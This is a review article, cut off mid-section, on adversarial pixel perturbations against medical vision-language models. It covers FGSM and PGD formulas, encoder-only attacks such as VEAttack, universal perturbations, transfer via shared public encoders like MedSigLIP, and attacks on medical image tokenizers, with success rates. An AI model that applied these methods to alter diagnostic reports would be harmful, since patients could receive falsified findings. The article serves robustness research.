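# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models that describe medical images

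## How a model turns a medical image into text, and what an attacker can change

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with a written prompt, and produces text. A medical VLM can draft a radiology report from a chest X-ray and a request for the findings, or answer a question about a photograph of a mole. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the text wrong. For example, the report may leave out a collapsed lung, or describe one in a healthy patient. Computer scientists found this weakness in ordinary image classifiers more than a decade ago, and later in medical ones, but most of the evidence on models that write medical text dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from small studies.

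*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) reviewed 16 medical VLMs, 15 of which were publicly available. An attacker can therefore download most of them and study how they convert images into text internally.

### One chest X-ray, step by step

MedGemma, a family of open medical models that Google published in 2025, is a convenient example because its developers describe each stage. An ordinary image file stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the software first resizes an X-ray to 896 × 896 pixels and rescales those values to between −1 and 1.

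The resized picture goes into the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into lists of numbers. MedGemma's encoder is a vision transformer with about 400 million parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). Hartsock and Rasool explain that a vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of small square patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, converts the list into an embedding, and adds information about the patch's position. Further layers combine information across patches, so the final embedding for a patch at the edge of the lung also reflects the rest of the chest. Each patch's embedding is called a patch token. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that MedGemma's language model receives 256 image tokens for each picture. This works out to one token for every 56 × 56 pixels.

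The projector, or alignment layer, then converts each token into a vector of the size the language model uses, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. In some VLMs, the projector is a single matrix multiplication.

The language model then lines up these vectors with the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the report is complete. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, write the probability of a whole report y as a product over its tokens:

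p(y | image, prompt) = p(y₁ | image, prompt) × p(y₂ | y₁, image, prompt) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, image, prompt) × …

In this formula, "image" means the projected tokens. The language model gets information about the pixels only through these 256 vectors, so changing them can affect any sentence of the report. Each token the model generates also depends on the tokens before it, so writing "no" before "effusion" in the first line can change the rest of the report.

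Developers usually start from a pretrained encoder. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes how CLIP is used to classify medical images and generate radiology reports, and also covers BioViL, an adaptation for biomedical images and text. BiomedCLIP applies CLIP's method to 15 million image-text pairs from scientific literature. For MedGemma's encoder, Google tuned SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million of those were patches from microscope slides, and the remaining 635,000 or so included X-rays, CT slices and skin photographs.

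Because of this reuse, one public file exposes the encoder of two MedGemma generations to attackers. Google released MedGemma's encoder separately as MedSigLIP. The download works at 448 × 448 pixels, but it has the same weights as the encoder inside MedGemma, apart from the numbers that mark patch positions. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google left the encoder frozen when it trained the next version and retrained only the language model. General-purpose VLMs also share encoders. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PA-Attack* that LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL combine a shared type of vision encoder, such as CLIP, with different language models.

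### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make a model make a mistake. If x is the original image and δ ("delta") is the perturbation, the model receives x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε ("epsilon"), is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value.

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower a pixel's value by up to 8 steps in the whole numbers of an image file. A grey value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A nearly black pixel with the value 3 can only range from 0 to 11, because a file cannot store a negative brightness. Published budgets vary widely. Mei and colleagues used 2/255 and 4/255 in their VEAttack experiments, while attacks without access to the model often need 16/255.

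A perturbation budget has to be read together with its pixel scale. MedGemma's input range, −1 to 1, is twice as wide as a range from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 grey steps is 16/255 on MedGemma's scale and 8/255 on the other. CT scans require a further conversion, because CT measures density in Hounsfield units, which software has to translate into brightness. MedGemma 1.5 does this separately for each of the three colour channels, spreading 2,048 Hounsfield units across the red channel and only 80 across the blue. A change of 8 brightness steps therefore corresponds to about 64 Hounsfield units in red and about 2.5 in blue.

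The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. An 896 × 896 pixel image with three colour channels contains about 2.4 million values, and the attacker may alter all of them at once.

### Computing the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes are effective because there are so many values to change. Suppose a unit in a neural network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of m. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, shifts the sum by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, even though each input still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its positive and negative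 effects mostly cancel.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrated an attack on a very simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is visible, though people can still read the digits. On photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, was enough to alter how a much larger network classified a picture.

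Deep networks are not simple sums, but over a short distance they behave much like one, and the gradient supplies the equivalent of the weights. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel value, which tells how much the model's error would rise if that value went up slightly. Training computes gradients in order to adjust the model's weights. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

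x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ ("theta") is the model's weights, y is the correct output, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero). Nearly every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. For a report-writing VLM, a natural choice of L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct report.

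One large step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a model's robustness. The update is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α ("alpha") is the step size, normally smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a pixel that starts at 120 can rise to 124 in four steps. If the gradient still points upward, the next step would take it to 125, and the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient reverses, the pixel moves back down. Many versions start from a random point within the budget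 instead of the original image.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images, and the final losses were close together. Based on this, they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. However, they tested classifiers on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the conjecture is only a working assumption for VLMs that write reports.

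### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can inspect

In an untargeted attack any wrong output will do, and the formulas above describe this case: they push the loss on the correct answer upward. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a particular false output, t, and pushes the loss on that output down. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two versions of FGSM side by side, and the targeted one differs only in its sign and its label:

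x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

For a chest X-ray with a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), an untargeted attack might produce a report about the wrong organ, which a radiologist would probably reject. A targeted attack could aim for a fluent report of a normal chest, which is usually harder to achieve and more dangerous.

Computing the gradient in either formula requires access to the model's weights. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can trace the loss from the finished report back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. A grey-box attacker has only the encoder and can't compute a loss on the report, so the attacker targets the embeddings instead, for instance by driving them away from their original values. This also takes less computation, since MedGemma's encoder has only about a tenth as many parameters as the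 4-billion-parameter language model behind it. A black-box attacker has neither part, and usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, one the attacker can inspect, and hopes for transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the target. Another method is to send the target many altered images and learn from its answers.

The same model can fall under different headings depending on how a hospital uses it. An unmodified MedGemma is open to white-box attack. If a company privately retrains MedGemma's language model but leaves the encoder unchanged, the result is a grey-box target. GPT-4 is a black box because OpenAI has not disclosed its weights or the design of its image encoder.

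Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) and Mei and colleagues call an attack grey-box when it has access only to the image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calls full access to the encoder "white-box", even though it computes its attack without the language model. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), grey-box attackers know which public encoder a system uses and build surrogates from it. A success rate reported as "white-box" may therefore come from an attacker with access to much less than the full model.

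### From medical classifiers to written reports

The first medical targets were classifiers, which assign an image to one of a few categories. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) used public data to build three classifiers: one for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for pneumothorax in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in magnified skin images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard network, for each task. They attacked the classifiers using PGD, both with access to the target's weights (white-box) and without it (black-box), and also using visible patches. They reported that white-box and black-box attacks were highly successful against every classifier. A year later, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that insurance fraud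 could be a motive for such attacks. Carne, in *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, described an example from that article in which added noise led an algorithm to diagnose benign moles as malignant with 100% confidence.

Thota, Veerla and colleagues (2024) extended attacks from plain classifiers to models trained on images and text together in *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*. They attacked PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology trained on 208,414 microscope images with descriptions, many of them from medical Twitter. They ran targeted PGD on 7,180 images of colon tissue from 50 cancer patients, covering nine tissue types, including tumour, normal lining and fat. They reported a 100% success rate for every type within ten steps. In the nine examples they printed, PLIP's confidence in its original label ranged from about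 50% to 95%, and its confidence in the false label was about 98% each time.

The size of the change behind that result is unclear because the team gave the budget as 0.3 without a pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would allow shifts of about 76 grey steps out of 255, which anyone would notice if the attack used them in full. Yet most of the altered images scored above 0.9 on a common similarity index where 1 means identical, so either the real changes were probably much smaller or the budget applied to some other scale. The team also attacked BiomedCLIP and mentioned similar misclassifications, but did not publish the data.

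PLIP also wrote no text. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of nine label phrases and returns the closest. An attack succeeds if it changes the label, which only requires moving the image's embedding closer to a wrong phrase than to the right one. Success is harder to judge for a written report, which isn't chosen from a fixed list. An attack may change some statements and leave others correct, or reword a sentence without changing its meaning. The projector and the language model also process the encoder's output before any text appears, and they can change the answer even when the image is unaltered. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, which matched images to label phrases as PLIP does, with the complete model on four sets of skin images. The encoder alone was more accurate on all four,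 by about 10 percentage points on average. Because so much can be lost or altered between the encoder and the answer, a 100% success rate against label matching can't be used as the success rate against generated reports.

Researchers therefore had to attack the descriptions directly. In the mammogram, MRI and ultrasound examples in *When Background Matters* (2026), the text after the attack still identifies the correct type of scan, but the key clinical details have changed.

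## How a small pixel change moves the encoder's representation

A grey-box attacker, who has access only to the vision encoder, targets the embedding instead of the report. The attacker can measure a perturbation's displacement, which is how far it moves the embedding from its original position. Encoder-only attacks try to control this displacement and rely on it to change the report.

### Two objectives that need only the encoder

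Let f(x) be the embedding the encoder produces for image x. An untargeted attack searches for the perturbation δ that makes the new embedding as unlike the original as the budget ε allows:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here "cos" is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A targeted attack picks another image and pulls the embedding towards that image's embedding:

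maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with the same limit on δ

CLIP also has a text encoder, so an attacker can aim for the embedding of a phrase such as "normal chest X-ray" instead of the embedding of an image. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier attacks of both kinds, and others that push the image's embedding away from that of a text describing the original picture. Other attacks replace cosine similarity with the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings.

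Neither formula includes the prompt or the language model, because the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the prompt. The embedding is therefore the same whether a doctor asks for a full report or only whether the heart is enlarged. The untargeted formula doesn't include the correct answer either. It uses the embedding of the unaltered image, which the attacker can get by running the encoder once, without knowing what the scan shows. However, the attacker can't directly control the wording of the output.

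With the untargeted objective, the gradient is zero at the unaltered image because the similarity is already at its maximum of 1, so the attack has no direction to move in. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* avoids this by first adding random noise with a scale of one millionth, far too small to see.

### A worked example with 150,528 pixel values

Suppose one number in the embedding, called a feature, is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour image. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01. A budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move each value by about 0.0078, or two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

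If the attacker matches every change to the sign of its weight, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the feature shifts by:

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If the attacker tosses a coin for each sign instead, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

The matched pattern therefore moves the feature about 388 times as far as the random one, even though both change every pixel value by the same amount. Its shift is also large compared with the feature's typical size before the attack, which is about 2.2 if positive and negative weights are mixed at random and pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

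Unlike the encoder in the example, a real encoder has non-linear layers, so attackers use PGD instead of one fixed sign pattern. The patch tokens of a common CLIP encoder contain 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 numbers, and the sign pattern that changes one of them most won't be the best for all the others. The encoder also rescales its internal values between layers, which limits how much a shift can grow. The example has no language model, so it doesn't show whether the text would change.

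### VEAttack: patch tokens instead of the class token

VEAttack (Mei et al., ICLR 2026) applies the untargeted objective to patch tokens. Earlier encoder attacks often used the class token, which CLIP adds to represent the whole picture and uses to match pictures with captions. But VLMs typically give their language models the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token affects the language model only through the changes it causes in the patch tokens.

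Mei and colleagues derived that, for equal shifts in the attacked tokens, attacking the class token has at most about 3/√n times the effect of attacking n patch tokens directly. With 256 patches, this limit is 3/16, or about 0.19. The derivation is heavily simplified. It follows a single attention layer in which all patches influence one another almost equally, and it assumes that one of the layer's matrices stretches vectors by a factor of about 1. The measured factor was 1.23, which would raise the limit to about 0.25.

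Their experiment is more convincing. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general-purpose VLM, they scored the model's captions against human-written ones using CIDEr, which rises with the overlap in wording. Captions of unaltered photographs scored 115.5. At a budget of 2/255, the score fell to 43.6 when they attacked only the class token, 10.8 when they attacked only the patch tokens, and 22.0 when they attacked both.

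The choice of distance measure also mattered. Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance left the caption score at 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean attack may concentrate its effect on a few dimensions that the projector might not be sensitive to.

### Why the shift survives the projector

The projector could, in principle, remove the displacement before it reaches the language model. Mei and colleagues show that a linear projector can't do this if its matrix W has no direction that it flattens to zero. Write Δz for the change in the patch tokens. The change in the projected tokens is then Δz multiplied by W, and its size has a lower limit:

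‖Δz W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) × ‖Δz‖

The double bars denote the size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. σ_min, the smallest singular value, is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any input. Mei and colleagues measured it at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a displacement of size 10 would have a size of at least 5.97 after projection. LLaVA's matrix maps 1,024 dimensions to 4,096, so it can keep every input direction distinct.

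The proof covers only linear projectors. A projector that averages neighbouring tokens into one, for example, could cancel shifts that point in opposite directions. The inequality also concerns only the size of the change. The language model receives different numbers but might still write the same sentence, so only tests on generated text can show whether the attack works.

### What VEAttack did to captions and answers

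Mei and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps on a CLIP encoder and tested three models that use it: OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They computed the attacked scores on 500 randomly chosen images and the clean scores on the full datasets. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Test | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Relative fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
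| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA, questions about text in pictures (accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE, whether a named object is present (F1 score, %) | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

The 75.7% fall for question answering reported in the paper's abstract is for TextVQA alone. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell much less. Mei and colleagues point out that the language model gave, on average, slightly less attention to image tokens (0.08 against 0.10) and more to prompt words (0.47 against 0.35) when answering questions than when writing captions. Guessing probably contributes too, since a model can answer many yes-or-no questions correctly without the picture.

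After VEAttack, the captions often described something unrelated to the image, such as food or a game controller. A white-box attack that targeted the words directly tended to leave parts of the original caption in place, such as "in the water". An attacker using VEAttack cannot choose which fact to change, and in one published failure the model still named the brand of a monitor correctly.

One perturbed image works for many prompts. When Mei and colleagues computed a white-box perturbation to spoil LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, it cut the COCO score from 115.5 to 13.1, but VQAv2 accuracy only fell from 74.5% to 45.9%. VEAttack's perturbation cut the two scores to 7.1 and 38.4%. A white-box attack computed for VQAv2 lowered accuracy on that benchmark further, to 25.3%, but left the caption score at 58.5.

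VEAttack was also about five times faster than a white-box method that combines several attacks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacking the COCO caption set at 4/255 took 8.5 hours, compared with an estimated 41.9 hours for the white-box method. The paper's headline figure of eightfold comes from a version of VEAttack with half as many steps and twice the perturbation budget. The white-box method did more damage, reducing the COCO score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero, compared with 7.1 and 10.1% for VEAttack.

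VEAttack gained little from access to the language model. When Mei and colleagues extended its objective to also disrupt the language model's internal states, the COCO score at 4/255 was 7.3 instead of 7.1, and the running time rose from about 52 minutes to more than three hours.

### Which layers of the encoder are most vulnerable

VEAttack targets the encoder's final output. Kim and colleagues (2024, revised June 2026) asked whether some parts inside the encoder make better targets. In each layer of a vision transformer, patches exchange information through attention. Query and key vectors determine how much each patch draws from every other patch, and value vectors hold the content it draws.

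For each of these parts, and for the attention weights themselves, Kim and colleagues computed perturbations aimed at the early, middle or late layers, or at all of them together. They then measured how much the language model's internal state had changed just before it began to write, and how often its answer changed. The answer was a word or phrase naming the main object in one of 1,000 photographs, and an attack counted as successful if the similarity between the old and new answers fell below a threshold. Attacks on the value vectors had these success rates:

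| Layers attacked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

On LLaVA-1.5, attacking every layer at once was far less effective than attacking only the middle ones. Kim and colleagues argue that including resistant layers weakens the attack, and that the middle layers are where the encoder combines local details into larger content. The difference was much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL, where attacks on all four choices of layers succeeded about 90% of the time or more. In InstructBLIP, attacks on the middle layers' query vectors succeeded 92.3% of the time, almost as often as attacks on the value vectors.

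*V-Attack* (2025) also targets value vectors, but for a different purpose, and it takes them from the encoder's final block. It argues that these vectors preserve more distinct local information than the final patch embeddings, which should help an attacker change one part of a description without altering the rest.

### One perturbation for many images

Kim and colleagues used their finding to build a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Instead of maximising the displacement for one picture, they maximised its average over 200,000 training photographs:

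maximise the average of 1 − cos( V(x + δ), V(x) ) over all training images x and all chosen layers

V(x) is the set of value vectors of one layer, and the perturbation δ is the same for every image. The attack on CLIP targeted layers 14 to 17 with a budget of 16/255, four to eight times as large as VEAttack's. A budget of 8/255 reportedly still had a meaningful effect.

The patterns were tested on 5,000 new photographs. An attack counted as successful if the new caption's similarity to the original caption fell below 0.7. The success rate was 95.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and 98.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. These rates include some ordinary variation in wording, since two captions of the same unaltered photograph also fell below 0.7 in 9.2% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 and 24.8% on Qwen2.5-VL.

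Results on question answering varied more. The attack cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 from 80.0% to 0.3%, and the model often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 46.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 78.8% to 42.8%. On a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 66.3%.

A single perturbation computed on the EVA-CLIP encoder also disrupted both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which use that encoder with different language models. Computing a perturbation this way took 3.19 hours, compared with 20.42 hours for methods that send gradients through the whole model. The attacker can then add it to new images without further optimisation.

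### Steering the embedding is harder than disrupting it

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, tested both objectives on four newer models. It used 1,000 photographs and, for the targeted attack, paired each with a randomly chosen target photograph. The attack ran for 50 steps and measured distance with mean squared error. Budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 to 51 grey steps. A separate language model judged whether the main idea of the one-sentence description had changed or, in the targeted case, whether the description matched the target photograph.

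| Model | Untargeted success, budget 0.05 | Targeted success, budget 0.05 | Targeted success, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The gap makes sense geometrically, because an untargeted attack can move the embedding in any direction that disrupts the description, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular region. That region is often distant, as when the image shows a dog and the target is a bedside lamp. Phi-3.5-Vision resisted the targeted attack at every budget but was nearly as vulnerable as the other models to the untargeted one.

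The untargeted rates warrant some caution because the paper reports no baseline for how often the judge would call two descriptions of the same unaltered image different. Kim and colleagues' results show that this baseline can matter, although they used a different model size and a numerical threshold instead of a judge.

In the August study, the encoder-only attack on Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds per image on a single high-end graphics processor, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. That failure may reflect how the whole-model attack was set up. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, also attacked whole models, and at 2/255 they reduced LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on 500 VQAv2 questions only from 87.4% to 80.4%. But they used only five steps at that budget and scored answers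 leniently. With 100 steps at the same budget, VEAttack reduced the same model's accuracy from 75.6% to 41.5%. Mei and colleagues' own comparisons show that white-box attacks can do much better than Fox and colleagues' result suggests.

### What carries over to medical models

VEAttack, the universal perturbations and the August 2026 attack were all tested on pictures of everyday objects and scenes, but parts of the argument also apply to medical images. The gradient calculation is the same for a chest X-ray, and the encoder-only objectives still need no prompt or diagnosis. The lower limit on the projected shift applies to any medical VLM with a suitable linear projector, although someone would have to measure the smallest singular value for each model.

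The worked example needs a small adjustment for greyscale scans. Software commonly copies each pixel's single brightness value into all three colour channels, so an attacker who edits a greyscale file can change 50,176 values instead of 150,528. The attacker must also make the same change in all three channels, even where the channels' weights have opposite signs. If those signs are random, the shift falls by half, from 11.8 to about 5.9, which is still nearly 200 times the effect of random noise.

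How far a given perturbation budget moves a medical encoder has to be measured. Training on scans may change which patterns the encoder responds to, and an image's appearance is a poor predictor of the effect. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) compared 200 images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found almost no correlation (r = −0.05) between the texture of the objects in an image and how strongly an attack disturbed the encoder. Earlier research had reported that this texture measure was the best predictor for ordinary image classifiers. The smooth grey areas of an X-ray therefore don't show whether it is more or less vulnerable than a photograph.

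The layer results also need new tests, since even the general-purpose encoders differed. Perturbations computed on one encoder don't always work on another. At 16/255, a perturbation that Mei and colleagues computed on Qwen-VL's encoder reduced that model's caption score to 19.3 but left LLaVA-1.5-7B's at 119.4, about its normal level. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) states that, in attacks on closed models, a perturbation built on a surrogate encoder must also change the target encoder's representation. A perturbation computed on public CLIP may therefore fail on a version that a company has retrained on scans.

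Targeted success rates are especially hard to apply to medical images. A normal chest X-ray and one with a small pneumothorax look far more alike than a dog and a lamp, so the attack may not have to move the embedding as far. But the attacker also has to change one finding while keeping the rest of the report plausible, which the tests on random pairs did not measure.

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) provides some direct medical evidence for the untargeted case. In its test on a small set of images, only 1% of the answers from LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model, were still correct after an encoder-only attack that used no labels.

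## Which internal changes do harm: evidence from medical image tokenizers

The version of LLaVA-Med that answered only 1% of questions correctly under an encoder-only attack uses MedITok, a discrete tokenizer that replaces each embedding with an entry from a fixed list of codes. The rest of the model works from those codes. MedGemma's encoder has no such step. The step lets researchers measure a perturbation's effect inside the encoder in two ways: how many codes it changed and how far it moved the embeddings. These two measurements don't always increase together, and some attacks change almost every code but leave nearly all the answers correct.

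### Encoder, codebook and boundaries

*Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedITok. Its encoder turns a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of embeddings. A quantizer then replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of 32,768 vectors that the developers train together with the encoder. A decoder can turn the resulting codes back into a picture, which lets the developers check that the codes have kept the detail of the original.

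If h is an embedding and e₁, e₂, … are the codebook entries, the rule is:

code of h = the k for which ‖h − eₖ‖ is smallest

Embeddings closest to the same codebook entry get the same code, so the codebook divides the embedding space into cells. Moving an embedding within its cell does not change the output, but even a tiny movement across the boundary between two cells changes the code, a change researchers call a flip.

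Suppose each embedding is a single number and the codes are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. An embedding of 3.4 gets code 3. A push of 0.2 moves it to 3.6 and changes its code to 4, a near neighbour of the original. A push of 6 moves it to 9.4 and changes its code to 9, which is very different. Each push counts as one flip, so the flip rate, the share of codes that changed, is the same in both cases.

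### The first attacks on general-purpose tokenizers

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe their work as the first on this subject. An attacker can't use gradients on the codes directly, because a very small change to a pixel usually leaves every code as it was and the gradient is therefore zero. They attacked the embeddings just before quantization instead:

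maximise the sum over all positions i of ‖ hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x) ‖², with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

This is an untargeted objective like VEAttack's, with squared distance in place of cosine similarity, and the attacker doesn't need the codebook.

Attacking UniTok, a general-purpose tokenizer, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 cut classification accuracy from 99.2% to 7.1% on 500 photographs from ten easy categories. When UniTok was the encoder of a VLM, the same budget cut VQAv2 accuracy from 73.2% to 43.9%. An attack through the whole model lowered it further, to 14.4%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that pulls an image's embeddings towards those of another image. At 4/255, a photograph of fruit received a caption about a Samoyed dog, and one of a train received a caption about a panda. The paper reports three examples of this attack but no success rate.

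They also counted flips, using tokenizers that represent each image with 128 codes. At 4/255, attacks that made a model misclassify the image changed about 127 codes on average, and attacks that failed changed 125 or 126. The number of flips is therefore a very poor guide to whether an attack works. But this comparison was between different images, and some may be harder to attack than others. A cleaner test is to attack the same images in two ways that produce the same number of flips but different amounts of movement.

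### A control that stops at the boundary

Loughzali and colleagues ran that test on medical images in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They used chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), retinal photographs (with or without diabetic eye disease that needs referral) and magnified photographs of skin lesions (malignant or benign). Each set had 256 images, half from each class. They attacked four tokenizers: MedITok, UniTok, LlamaGen VQ-16 (which has a single codebook) and one that uses finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which has no learned codebook.

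They set their budgets on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, so their 2/255 equals 1/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, or one grey level in an ordinary image file. Two appendix tables label the same budgets "pixel convention", which could mean the usual scale. The figures below follow the main text.

The study compared three ways of computing a perturbation, all with PGD:

- The supervised attack uses the correct diagnosis. Its gradient runs from a disease classifier back through the decoder, the quantizer and the encoder to the pixels.
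- The label-free attack uses only the public weights of the tokenizer. It pushes each embedding towards the nearest boundary and keeps pushing after the code has flipped.
- The control is the same as the label-free attack until a code flips. From then on, it gains nothing by moving that embedding further.

A simple measure of the distance to a boundary shows how the last two differ. Let a be an embedding's original code and b the nearest other code:

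margin = ‖h − a‖² − ‖h − b‖²

The margin is negative while the embedding keeps its code, zero on the boundary and positive after the code flips. In the number-line example, it is −0.2 at 3.4, +0.2 at 3.6 and 40.8 at 9.4. The label-free attack gains from moving the embedding on to 9.4, but the control gains nothing from moving it further once it has passed 3.5.

### Why the two attacks damage different classifiers

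Loughzali and colleagues measured the damage with two classifiers. An ordinary image classifier diagnosed the image that the decoder rebuilt from the codes, and a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum, diagnosed the codes directly. They scored both with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

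At 2/255, the supervised attack cut the AUC on reconstructed images to 0.013 or less for all four tokenizers. On the same perturbed images, the linear classifier still had average AUCs between 0.744 and 0.780. The label-free attack had the opposite effect on MedITok. The AUC on reconstructed images fell only from 0.954 to 0.923, but the AUC from the codes fell from 0.919 to 0.239.

Loughzali and colleagues call this path-dependence. For the supervised attack, much of it follows from the design. They computed the attack against the classifier of reconstructed images, which was already fragile. Its AUC fell to zero at every budget when they attacked it directly, without a tokenizer. The perturbation only had to produce codes that decode into a picture this classifier misjudges, so it did not need to disturb the linear classifier. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they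 aimed a supervised attack at a classifier that used UniTok's codes. The label changed, but the decoded picture still resembled the original, and UniTok classified it correctly. A supervised attack seems to damage whichever classifier it was built for. Loughzali and colleagues never aimed one at the linear classifier, so such an attack might lower its AUC below 0.744.

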